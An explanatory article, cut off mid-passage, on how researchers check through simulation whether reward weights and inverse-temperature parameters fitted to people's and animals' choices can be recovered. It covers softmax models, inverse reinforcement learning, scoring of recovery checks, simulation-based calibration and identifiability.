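# Parameter recovery checks for reward models fitted to behavior

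## Inferring rewards and rationality from observed choices

A parameter recovery check uses simulation to test a model of behavior. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers fit such models to the choices of people and animals to estimate two things that nobody can observe: how much the chooser values each outcome, and how consistently the choices follow those values. A fitting program will usually return estimates whether or not they mean anything. So the researcher simulates choices from an artificial chooser whose values she has set, then checks whether the program recovers those values.

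### Weights and consistency in a food choice

*An Open Dataset of Human Electroencephalographic and Behavioural Responses to Food Images* (2026) describes a task in which participants see two foods at a time and press a key for the one they would rather eat. Each participant is shown every possible pair of 25 foods once, and so makes 300 choices. The experimenters want to use these choices, along with the participant's own ratings of the foods, to produce a short description of what the person cares about.

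A reward model does that. It is a formula, with free parameters, for how much someone values each outcome. For food the usual formula is a weighted sum:

V(food) = w₁ × taste + w₂ × health

The reward weights w₁ and w₂ express how much each feature of the food counts. Someone with weights of 0.8 for taste and 0.2 for health might rate a chocolate bar 8 for taste and 2 for health, and an apple 5 for taste and 9 for health. The total reward is then 6.8 for the bar and 5.8 for the apple.

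If people always took the option they valued more, this person would never pick the apple over the bar. Real people do, now and then. Their attention wanders, or they had chocolate an hour ago. Modelers usually allow for this with the softmax choice rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × its value). For two options A and B:

P(A) = exp(β V(A)) / (exp(β V(A)) + exp(β V(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (V(A) − V(B))))

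Here β is the rationality parameter, which psychologists often call the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. They take the chocolate bar 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3, and the probability approaches 100% as β increases further. Only the difference in value between the options matters, so choices are more predictable when that difference is larger. Papers on inverse reinforcement learning often call a chooser who follows this rule "Boltzmann-rational". The word "rational" somewhat overstates what β measures, which is only consistency with one's own values, so somebody who reliably picks the worst food on the table because they love it has a high β.

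Fitted weights differ a good deal between experiments. *Do Disadvantageous Social Contexts Influence Food Choice?* (2020) reports how strongly taste and health drove choices between a tastier food and a healthier one in three laboratory experiments. An extra unit of taste multiplied the odds of choosing a food by 1.70 in one experiment, 2.96 in another and 4.27 in the last. For health, the multipliers were 2.66, 1.67 and 1.03, the last statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Regression coefficients like these already include β, because choices determine the size of the rewards only relative to the noise, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes. To report weights and β separately, a modeler has to set the scale by convention, for instance by making the weights add up to 1.

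Researchers also estimate these two kinds of quantity from animals' choices. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, analyzed the choices of 14 mice between two juices in varying amounts, with an odor signaling each offer. They fitted a logistic curve, the two-option form of the softmax rule. For each session, the fit gave a relative value, which is the ratio of quantities at which the mouse was indifferent, and an inverse temperature, which describes how sharply its choices switched around that ratio. A relative value of 2 would mean that the mouse valued two drops of the less-liked juice as much as one drop of its favorite.

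A fit can estimate both a weight and the inverse temperature β only if the two affect choices differently. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (2026), a study of how people divide their concern between themselves and others, checks this by simulation. Raising the weight on the other person's interest mainly made altruistic choices more common, while raising β mainly made them less variable. A fit to behavior in that task may therefore be able to estimate both.

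### Finding the best-fitting values

Fitting uses the softmax rule to infer parameter values from observed choices. For a candidate set of values, the researcher computes the probability that the model assigns to each choice the person made, then multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole sequence. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the values that make this likelihood as large as possible.

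Suppose the person above chooses between the chocolate bar and the apple three times, picking bar, bar, apple. We hold the weights fixed and vary only β. At β = 0, each option has probability one half, so the likelihood of these choices is 0.125. At β = 1, the likelihood is 0.144. At β = 3, it falls to 0.043 because the model gives the apple a probability of only about 0.05. The maximum is 0.148, at β ≈ 0.69, where the probability of choosing the bar is two thirds. This is so close to the likelihood at β = 1 that three choices give almost no grounds for preferring 0.69 to 1. With hundreds of choices, the peak is normally much sharper.

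In practice, researchers work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain that this is done because a product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. They also warn that optimization programs climb from a starting guess to the nearest peak of the likelihood, which may not be the highest, and advise running the search from many random starting points and keeping the best result. The complete procedure that turns data into parameter values, including the search, is called the estimator. Maximum likelihood is the most common estimator, but others include Bayesian methods, which combine the likelihood with a prior belief about plausible values.

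### When one choice leads to the next

Each move a person makes while crossing a road affects the choices that follow, whereas picking an apple has little effect on which pair of foods comes up next. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted models to the behavior of 52 people who steered a simulated pedestrian through traffic, with 30 seconds to reach the other side. At each moment, a participant could move in one of four directions or do nothing. Doing nothing gains no ground, but it may be the best option if a gap is about to open.

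The standard framework for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (here, where the pedestrian and the vehicles are, which Kim and colleagues encode in 113 numbers), actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for the next state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with no further memory of how the chooser got there. The value of an action then has two parts, what it brings now and what it leads to:

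Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of being in each. In a road-crossing example with γ = 0.9, standing safely across the road has value 10, standing at the kerb of an empty road has value 9, and getting hit has value −5. Stepping out now carries no immediate reward and a one-in-five chance of a collision, so its value is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5) = 6.3. Waiting carries an immediate reward of −1 for the lost time, after which the road is sure to be empty, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the pedestrian waits 69% of the time.

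Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from observed sequences of states and actions, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and works out how to behave. The rest of the setup is much the same as in the food experiment. For example, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), the reward of a state is again a weighted sum of features, the softmax rule applies to β × Q, and the likelihood of a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities at each step.

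But fitting takes more computation, because Q depends on all future rewards. Each time the program tries a new set of weights, it has to solve the decision problem again before it can compute any probabilities. The method just mentioned runs 100 rounds of value updates for each set of weights. This nesting of a planning problem inside a search over rewards is the main reason that IRL takes so much computation.

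### The same model from economics

Economists have been inferring rewards from observed choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and show that researchers in the two fields arrived at the same softmax formula from separate starting points.

In economics, Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices assumed that each option has, besides its measurable value, a random extra value that the chooser knows and the researcher can't see. Rust extended the idea to sequences of decisions in 1987. In these models, the chooser always takes the best option, and the choices look random only because part of each option's value is hidden from the researcher. If the hidden values follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice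 probabilities are exactly those given by softmax, and 1/β is the scale of the distribution.

In machine learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, and in 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the softmax form in a different way, from a principle of least commitment. They chose the most random behavior that collects, on average, the same total of each feature as the observed person does. Rawat and Rust show that this amounts to maximum likelihood. So when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the model's pedestrian at the best-fitting weights makes as much forward progress and has as many collisions, on average, as the real one.

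Both derivations make the value of a state a smoothed maximum over the available actions, V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s,a)), so the value of the present choice reflects the randomness of later ones. An earlier Bayesian version of IRL, from 2007, used the ordinary maximum instead and treated the randomness as error, which makes it a slightly different model. A bigger difficulty is that β can be interpreted in different ways. A low estimate may describe a careless chooser, or a careful one who responds to things the researcher never measured. The formula is the same in either case, but the name "rationality parameter" favors the first interpretation.

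The fields also want the reward for different purposes, but both value it because it should carry over to new circumstances, while a summary of past behavior would not. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences over cars under the country's long-standing high car taxes, then computed what people would do under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. They also describe a route-choice model for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips. For uses like these, the estimated reward has to be close to the right one, not just reproduce the observed choices.

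### No true reward to compare with

Most measurements can be checked against a known value, as when a thermometer is held in melting ice. We have no such value for how much a person cares about taste or what a meerkat wants, so estimates of these can't be checked directly. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) applies IRL to recordings of meerkats and acknowledges that true rewards are unavailable in that setting. It instead compares how often the model's meerkats and the real ones move between the zones of their habitat.

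Measuring how well a model fits behavior is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the model has recovered the true rewards, since quite different rewards can produce identical behavior. In an extreme case given by Rawat and Rust, the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of how often people take it, and the model fits perfectly, whatever people actually wanted.

People can also be asked how they weigh their options. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, each option described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they thought they had given to each attribute. Reported and fitted weights agreed rather well, with an average correlation within a person of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. This agreement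 is encouraging because the two methods are so different. But the study was designed to test how accurately people can report their own weights, so it treated the fitted weights as the standard. When the two disagree, the comparison alone can't show which is wrong. The model used as the standard also had to be chosen with care, because the one that adds up graded weights, as in the food example, described only 40% of participants. The rest seemed to use shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute.

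Simulation partly solves this problem. If a researcher generates the choices from a model, she knows the true parameters and can compare the estimates with them. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tests its method on simulated environments with known rewards before applying it to real mice. A parameter recovery check applies the same idea to the specific model and experiment being used. Wilson and Collins call it a crucial part of any model-based analysis, but they also describe success as the best case one could hope for, because the processes in a mind are likely to be far more complicated than the model.

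### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion about what a recovery check proves comes from running together three questions.

Whether choices can determine a model's parameters depends on the model and the experiment, whichever program is used to fit the model. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited data from the model would fix its value. If the tastier food in every pair were also healthier by the same margin, even a million choices would not separate the weight on taste from the weight on health. Real experiments are finite, so a parameter also needs to be practically identifiable, meaning that the data fix its value closely enough to be useful. Three choices between a chocolate bar and an apple were too few to do this for β. Morris and colleagues found by simulation that they needed a number of trials as large as the 100 they used to measure individuals' weights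 and choice strategies accurately.

Even when the data contain enough information to identify the parameters, the estimation program may fail to recover them. It may stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, or its estimates may be systematically too high or too low. It may also have a bug, which Wilson and Collins, speaking from experience, consider fairly likely when a recovery check goes badly.

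The data can determine a model's parameters, and an estimator can recover them accurately, even if people don't choose the way the model describes. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, for example, assumes that people add up rewards over the entire future. Kim and colleagues instead modeled pedestrians' foresight as limited and varying with the traffic. On crossings not used for fitting, their model's favored action matched the participant's at 65% of moments, compared with 55% for the standard model. Refitting the standard model to choices simulated from it would not reveal this mismatch, because the simulated pedestrians do consider the entire future.

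## How a recovery check is run and scored

Wilson and Collins give a simple procedure for a recovery check in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, but the researcher still has to decide which values to simulate from and how to score the result. A poor choice of either can make a weak experiment look strong.

### The steps

A researcher who already has real data can proceed like this:

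1. Fit the model to the real choices and keep the estimates for each participant.
2. Choose the generating values, meaning the parameter values to simulate from. They may be the estimates from step 1, or they may come from elsewhere.
3. Simulate the same task, with the same options, payoffs and number of trials that the participants had.
4. Refit the model to the simulated choices using the estimator from step 1, including its bounds, its priors and its number of starting points.
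5. Repeat with new simulated choices, and usually with new generating values.
6. Compare the recovered values with the generating values, one parameter at a time.

Steps 3 and 4 are meant to keep the simulated data from having any advantage over the real data. Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) took this precaution in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*. Their monkeys chose between two pictures to earn juice, in blocks of 80 trials, and at some point between trials 30 and 50 the better option became the worse one without warning. For the recovery check, the researchers gave the simulated monkeys the reward schedules and reversal points of the actual experiment. They simulated each block only once, so that the simulated data contained no more trials than the real data. They then fitted the simulated data the same way they had fitted the real data, estimating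 one parameter from each monkey's entire dataset and the rest session by session, with 100 random starting points per fit.

Simulating more trials than the participants completed would make recovery look better than it is. *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information* (2018), a study of visual perception, notes that recovery depends on the estimation method and even more on the amount of data. The parameter search also affects recovery. Wilson and Collins know of no fixed rule for the number of starting points, and suggest plotting the best likelihood found so far against the number of starts until the curve levels off. Starting the refit at the generating values would be a mistake, because those values are unknown for real data.

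Learning tasks need extra care in step 3, because what a participant learns depends on what they chose. The CPM library's *Parameter Recovery*, a software tutorial, therefore uses two versions of the same model. In the simulating version, the model picks an option at random according to its softmax probabilities and then learns from that option's payoff. In the fitting version, it learns from the payoffs of the recorded choices. A simulated agent that learned from a real participant's payoffs would learn about options it hadn't chosen.

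The number of repetitions in step 5 depends on how precise the scores need to be. With N simulated agents and a true correlation of r between generating and recovered values, the standard error of the measured correlation is about (1 − r²)/√N. If r is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.08 with 20 agents and 0.04 with 100. Hundreds of refits take little compute for the food-choice model but a lot in inverse reinforcement learning, where every fit requires solving a planning problem many times.

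### The bandit example

Wilson and Collins demonstrate the check on a task with two slot machines, known as a two-armed bandit. One machine pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%, and the simulated player makes 1,000 plays. The player starts by valuing both machines at zero. After each play, it updates the value Q of the machine it chose:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a payout and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves toward the latest outcome. This update is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. The softmax rule then turns the two values into choice probabilities, so the model has two free parameters, α and β.

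They drew α uniformly between 0 and 1, and β from a distribution written Exp(10), which only makes sense here as an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. They then simulated a player with those values and estimated its parameters by maximum likelihood, repeating this 1,000 times with new values each time. Recovered and generating values agreed fairly well overall. β was recovered best when its true value was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimate of α was also more often off by more than 0.25.

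High values of β are hard to recover because players with different high values make nearly the same choices. Suppose the player has learned the payout rates exactly, so that the machines' values differ by 0.6. At β = 10 it picks the worse machine about 2.5 times in 1,000 plays, and at β = 20 about 6 times in a million, so 1,000 plays are barely enough to distinguish the two. When β is close to zero, choices are nearly random whatever the player has learned, so they contain little information about the learning rate.

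Because the distribution of β has a mean of 10, about 37% of the simulated players have a β above 10, and another 10% have one below 1. Almost half therefore fall outside the range where recovery works best. A single correlation over all 1,000 players would mix those inside this range with those outside it, which is one reason Wilson and Collins strongly recommend plotting recovered values against generating values. The plot also shows whether estimates tend to be too high or too low.

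Their advice on the range of generating values depends on what the researcher knows. If she has already fitted real data, she should match the range of those fits. If she has no data yet but others have published the model, she can use the range they found. For a new model, their advice is to simulate as widely as possible to learn where recovery breaks down. A parameter only has to be recoverable in the range that real participants occupy. If the real estimates later fall outside the range she tested, she should repeat the check.

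When recovery fails, they suspect either a bug or an experiment with too little data to support the model. Even when it succeeds, they advise humility, because the model itself may be too simple and they see no easy answer to that problem.

### Where the generating values come from

The most direct option is to use each participant's fitted values. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (2023), a study of a test of implicit attitudes, defines the check this way, and Woo and colleagues used it for their monkeys. Wu, Fu and colleagues did the same in *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas* (2026), where 127 adolescents and 134 adults played 120 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. One parameter, the reward weight, is the extra reward a player gets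 from mutual cooperation on top of the tokens earned. The researchers generated 100 synthetic datasets from the participants' estimates and correlated the recovered values with the originals.

Using fitted values to generate the data tests the model in the region that the study's conclusions are about. But fitted values contain estimation error, which makes them more spread out than the true values, and the errors in two parameters may be correlated. If so, the generating values are already correlated before the check begins, which makes it harder to tell whether refitting adds more correlation.

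Some researchers fit a smooth distribution to the estimates and draw new values from it. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* (2025), a study of how people judge durations, did this separately for each parameter. It first removed any data point with a parameter more than three interquartile ranges from the median, which left 150 to 177 points per model. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* (2024) also drew new individuals from group-level distributions. Drawing each parameter separately makes the generating values uncorrelated, which is useful because any correlation among the recovered values must then come from the fit or from chance. But if the parameters are correlated across people, separate draws also produce some combinations that no participant has.

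A grid of parameter values is good at revealing bias at particular values because it provides many datasets at the same known value. *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (2019) systematically varied all four parameters of its model and simulated 60 virtual participants for each combination. Recovery was very accurate in general, but the estimates of sensitivity to reward and punishment tended to be too low when the true values were medium or high. The number of fits rises quickly with the number of parameters. Five levels for each of four parameters make 625 combinations, and simulating 60 virtual participants for each would require 37,500 fits.

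Drawing parameters uniformly covers the same range with fewer simulations. Rosenbaum, Grassie and colleagues (2022), in *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory*, simulated 10,000 subjects for each of four models of how people aged 8 to 27 learn the values of different "point machines". They drew every parameter uniformly from its full allowed range and found correlations between 0.75 and 0.90. The range for β went from nearly 0 to 30, but the prior used in fitting puts at most about 4% of its weight above 15, so around half of the simulated subjects had a β that the researchers considered unlikely. They also tested their chosen model over the balance of learning from good and bad outcomes that their participants showed, and found that recovery was reasonable.

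Zhou, Lindström and colleagues (2025), in *Learning reduces ingroup bias more with perceived losses than gains across cultures*, compromised between the two approaches. They let learning rates vary from 0 to 1 but kept another parameter, β, between 0 and 3, the range their participants showed. This β converts expectations into ratings and isn't a rationality parameter. Across 100 simulations, the correlations for this learning model all exceeded 0.88.

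The last option is to draw parameter values from a prior or some other broad distribution, which a researcher can do before seeing any data. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, did this for a model of people who choose between colored options and are told to ignore where on the screen the options appear. They simulated 200 agents making 200 choices each, with one of the reward sequences from the real experiment. Their hierarchical Bayesian fit recovered both the group-level parameters and individual agents' parameters well.

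| Generating values | Recent examples | What good recovery shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' fitted values | Woo and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | The fit works in the region where the real estimates lie | Estimation error exaggerates differences between people |
| New draws from a distribution fitted to participants | *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models*; *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* | The fit works for new people from a similar group | The fitted distribution may be too wide or too narrow |
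| Uniform draws from a range | Rosenbaum and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | The fit works across the range, if a plot confirms it | Many simulated agents may resemble no real participant |
| Broad distribution chosen in advance | Ben-Artzi and colleagues | The design is adequate for a wide variety of people | The result depends on a guess about what people are like |

### Twenty choices between a chocolate bar and an apple

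In the earlier food example, the person valued the chocolate bar at 6.8 and the apple at 5.8. The difference is 1, so the log-odds of choosing the bar, log(P/(1 − P)), equal β. If the true β is 1.5, the probability of choosing the bar is 0.818, and we can simulate 20 choices with that probability. If the simulated person takes the bar k times, the maximum likelihood estimate of β is log(k/(20 − k)).

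If 16 of the 20 choices are bars, the estimate is 1.39, and if 17 are, it is 1.73, so 20 choices cannot produce an estimate of exactly 1.5. The standard error of the estimate is approximately 1/√(nP(1 − P)), where n is the number of choices. Here it is about 0.58, more than a third of the true value of 1.5.

The estimates are also too high on average, because log-odds change faster as the proportion approaches 1. Going from 16 bars to 18 raises the estimate by 0.81, while going from 16 to 14 lowers it by only 0.54. The usual approximation for this bias is (2P − 1)/(2nP(1 − P)), or about 0.11.

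In about 1.8% of datasets, the simulated person takes the bar all 20 times. The estimate is then infinite, since a higher β always makes such a record more probable. This makes the average estimate infinite too. Without those datasets, the average is 1.59.

A fitting program usually has an upper bound on β and returns that bound instead of infinity. Something like this seems to happen in the CPM tutorial, which prints the fits for its first five simulated participants. One has a β of exactly 10 and another has a learning rate of exactly 1, the upper bounds that the tutorial sets. Wilson and Collins say that an estimate at a bound is often, though not always, a red flag. A researcher who finds many such estimates should report their number, because an average that includes them depends on where she set the bound.

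With 200 choices, the standard error falls to about 0.18 and the bias to about 0.01. When more choices aren't available, adding half a count to each option before taking the log-odds removes most of the bias. The estimate becomes log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)), a correction that J. B. S. Haldane and Francis Anscombe both proposed in 1956. For 20 choices, the corrected estimates average 1.503, and the estimate for a person who always takes the bar is 3.71 instead of infinity. The corrected estimates still have a standard deviation of 0.60, so any single one is a rough guess.

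### What each score measures

Bias is the average of the recovered value minus the generating value. It matters most to a researcher who wants to interpret the size of a parameter, for instance to say that people weigh taste twice as heavily as health. Overall bias can hide errors, since overestimates for some people and underestimates for others may cancel out. Computing bias separately for low, medium and high generating values avoids this.

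Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared difference between recovered and generating values. It reflects both bias and scatter, because at a fixed generating value its square equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates. With the half-count correction, the root mean squared error in the 20-choice example is 0.60, almost all of it from scatter. The error is in the same units as the parameter, so a reader can compare it with the differences the study is about. For example, an error of 0.60 is too large for a study of people whose β differs by 0.3.

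Interval coverage tests the uncertainty a researcher reports with an estimate. If she gives 95% confidence intervals, about 95% of them should contain the generating value. In the 20-choice example, a standard interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the uncorrected estimate. It contains 1.5 whenever the simulated person takes the bar between 13 and 19 times, which happens in 96% of datasets. So the intervals reflect the uncertainty accurately, even though the estimates are imprecise. Coverage well below 95% would mean the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

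Correlations among the recovered values show whether errors in estimating one parameter go with errors in estimating another. If a researcher draws α and β independently and their recovered values have a correlation of −0.6, the fit must tend to underestimate one when it overestimates the other. Wilson and Collins suggest that rewriting the model in terms of different parameters, or redesigning the experiment, can sometimes remove such a trade-off. If the trade-off remains, they consider it crucial to report it. Otherwise somebody may find the same correlation in real data and conclude that fast learners choose less consistently. In the extreme case, no amount of data can separate two parameters, as with β and the overall scale of the reward weights.

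The most common score is the correlation between generating and recovered values. It only measures how well the estimates preserve the relative differences between people, so a program that always returned double the true β would have a perfect correlation of 1 despite a serious bias. Correlation is enough for a study of whether, say, people with a higher β are older, but not for one that needs the right value of β.

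### The same experiment can score 0.65 or 0.87

With every simulated person at β = 1.5, the correlation doesn't exist, because there are no differences to preserve. To calculate one, the researcher has to decide how much the simulated people differ. Suppose their true values of β have standard deviation σ, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation s. Then the correlation is

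r = σ/√(σ² + s²)

Take 20 choices per person, so that s is about 0.58. If people's true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, r is about 0.65. With a standard deviation of 1.0, it is about 0.87. The task, the number of choices and the estimator are the same in both cases, and so is the typical error for each person. (This is a normal approximation. It gives everyone the same standard error and ignores infinite estimates, so a real simulation would give somewhat different numbers.)

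This makes fixed standards for r hard to defend. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* rates recovery as poor if r is below 0.5, fair up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. By these standards, recovery in the 20-choice experiment is fair for the first group and good for the second. Drawing the generating values uniformly from a very wide range could raise r into the excellent range without improving the experiment.

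Simulating from participants' own fitted values doesn't quite solve this problem, because those values include estimation error as well as real differences. In the first group, the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the estimation error 0.58, so the fitted values have a standard deviation of about 0.77. A researcher who simulates from them will get a correlation of about 0.80 instead of the correct 0.65, and her check will overstate how well the experiment can tell these people apart. The overstatement is largest when the data are poorest, which is when an accurate check would be most useful.

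Simulating from hierarchical estimates has the opposite effect and makes recovery look worse than it is. A hierarchical model fits the whole group at once and pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when that person's data are weak. This usually makes individual estimates more accurate but less spread out than the true values. In the first group, the ideal amount of pulling reduces the standard deviation of the estimates to about 0.33, and simulating from them gives a correlation of about 0.49.

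The best option in this example is to estimate how much people truly differ, after allowing for estimation error, and then simulate new people with that spread. Hierarchical models estimate this spread as a group-level parameter. If the estimate is close to 0.5, the check will give a correlation close to 0.65. With few participants, the estimate may be far from the true spread, so it makes sense to try several plausible spreads and report how the correlation changes.

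Wilson and Collins also suggest using recovery simulations to estimate statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real difference. (Their definition says the reverse, evidently by mistake.) The same numbers can illustrate this. Suppose the average β of two groups of 30 people differs by 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. If the researcher could observe β directly, a standard t-test would detect the difference about 86% of the time. With β estimated from 20 choices per person, the test would detect it only about half the time. For a researcher comparing adolescents with adults, power is more useful to know than r.

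### The parametric bootstrap

A recovery check is closely related to the parametric bootstrap, a version of the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The parametric bootstrap simulates many datasets from one fitted model and refits the model to each. The spread of the refitted values estimates the standard error, and the difference between their average and the original fitted value estimates the bias.

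If a real participant takes the chocolate bar 17 times out of 20, the estimate of β is 1.73. Simulating from 1.73 and using the same approximations as before gives a standard error of about 0.63 and a bias of about 0.14. Subtracting the bias lowers the estimate to about 1.60. If the participant's true β is 1.5, the correct standard error and bias are 0.58 and 0.11. The bootstrap figures are slightly off because they are simulated from the estimate instead of the true β, but they are close enough to be useful.

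Like a parametric bootstrap, a recovery check that uses fitted values as generating values simulates data from those values and refits the model. The bootstrap simulates hundreds of datasets for one participant to find out how uncertain that participant's estimate is. A recovery check often simulates one dataset per participant and summarizes the results across the group. A researcher who simulates many datasets per participant can measure both individual uncertainty and recovery across the group, and can see whether the error is similar for everyone or comes mostly from a few people with extreme values.

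### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian fitting returns a distribution of plausible values, the posterior, so comparing a single recovered value with the generating value leaves much of the output unchecked. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a check for the entire distribution. The researcher draws a generating value from the prior, simulates a dataset, fits the model and takes, say, 99 random draws from the posterior. She then counts the draws that are smaller than the generating value. This count, called the rank, can be anything from 0 to 99 in this example. She repeats the procedure many times and plots a histogram of the ranks.

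If the program is correct, the histogram should be flat apart from random variation. Drawing a parameter from the prior and then data from the model gives the same combinations, with the same frequencies, as drawing the data first and then a parameter from the posterior. So for any given dataset, the generating value is one more draw from the posterior, equally likely to take any position among the other 99.

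The shape of the histogram helps diagnose errors. When the posteriors are too narrow, the generating value often falls outside all the draws, so ranks pile up at both ends. When they are too wide, the ranks pile up in the middle. If the program tends to overestimate a parameter, low ranks become too common. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulated datasets for each bar of the histogram and add a band showing how much the bars should vary by chance.

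They also show why one simulated dataset isn't enough. Suppose the true mean is 0, the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1, and the single observation happens to be 2.1. A correct program returns a posterior centered on 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is about 1.5 standard deviations away. A faulty program that uses variances of 10 returns the same center with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the truth is comfortably inside. Judged on this one run, the faulty program looks better. (The paper prints the two posterior variances as though they were standard deviations, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is.)

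A histogram can be flat even when the data are uninformative. If a program ignored the choices and returned the prior, its ranks would be uniform, because the generating value came from the prior too. A parameter that the data can't determine can therefore pass simulation-based calibration and still have a correlation near zero between its generating and recovered values. Calibration tests whether the program reports its uncertainty correctly, and the correlation helps to show whether that uncertainty is small enough to distinguish people. Talts and colleagues state that calibration tests only the computation and doesn't guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

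Drawing from the prior raises the same issue as drawing from a wide uniform range. A program may work well for most datasets the prior allows but badly for the one the researcher has. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by drawing generating values from the posterior for the real data, which is the Bayesian counterpart of simulating from fitted values. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the steps. The researcher simulates a new dataset from each of these values, then fits the model to the real and simulated data together. She needs both because the posterior from the real data now serves as the prior, and the ranks are uniform only if the new fit starts from that posterior.

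Both versions detect a problem without fixing it. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) aims to correct the intervals of an approximate method so that they are at least roughly calibrated.

### How the check became routine

Talts and colleagues trace the Bayesian version to a 2004 method by John Geweke, which alternates between simulating data from parameters and parameters from data, then checks whether the parameters still follow the prior. This can take a long time to give a usable answer. In 2006, Samantha Cook, Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin simplified the approach by checking where each generating value falls in its posterior. Their test assumed a continuous scale, but a finite number of posterior draws allows only a finite number of positions, so the test could raise false alarms that counting ranks avoids. When Talts and colleagues ran it on a simple regression that their software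 was known to fit accurately, it wrongly indicated serious problems.

The recovery check was well established in cognitive modeling before Wilson and Collins published their 2019 guide. They cite a 2011 paper by Håkan Nilsson and colleagues for the check, and work by Nathaniel Daw from the same year for the point about parameters trading off. In 2018, *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information* described the check as a recommended and essential step, and reported correlations of about 0.9 or higher for every parameter. The 2019 guide added a short recipe with example code, written for beginners, that other researchers could cite. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* cites it for the definition of the check, and Ben-Artzi and colleagues present their own check as one of several validation steps that follow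 established standards.

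## What mathematical results say can be recovered

If two sets of parameter values give every possible choice the same probability, no dataset can distinguish them. A recovery check can then fail, because a researcher who simulates choices from the first set may get back the second. More trials or a better fitting program can't fix this. Rawat and Rust call it a foundational problem for both economists and machine-learning researchers. For the common reward models, mathematicians have worked out which parameter values are interchangeable.

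### The scale of the rewards

The person in the food example takes the chocolate bar 73% of the time at β = 1. If both weights are doubled and β is halved, the probability is still 73%, because it depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. In general, multiplying all rewards by a positive number c and dividing β by c leaves every choice probability unchanged. This also holds for sequences of choices, since the value Q of every action is multiplied by c too.

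Suppose a researcher overlooks this and estimates both β and an overall size c for the weights, when their true product is 2. A program that increases the likelihood in very small steps stops once the product reaches 2, but its estimate of β depends on the starting values. Starting from β = 1 and c = 1, it ends at β = 1.41. Starting from β = 3 and c = 1, it ends at β = 2.91, with an equally good fit. In a plot of recovered against generating β, the scatter then mostly reflects the starting values, while the recovered products βc lie close to the diagonal when plotted against the generating products.

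The usual remedy is to fix one of the two by convention, but van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, object that such a convention is itself a strong psychological assumption. Take the learning model from the slot-machine example, and let a payout of 1 have a subjective worth of ρ:

Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

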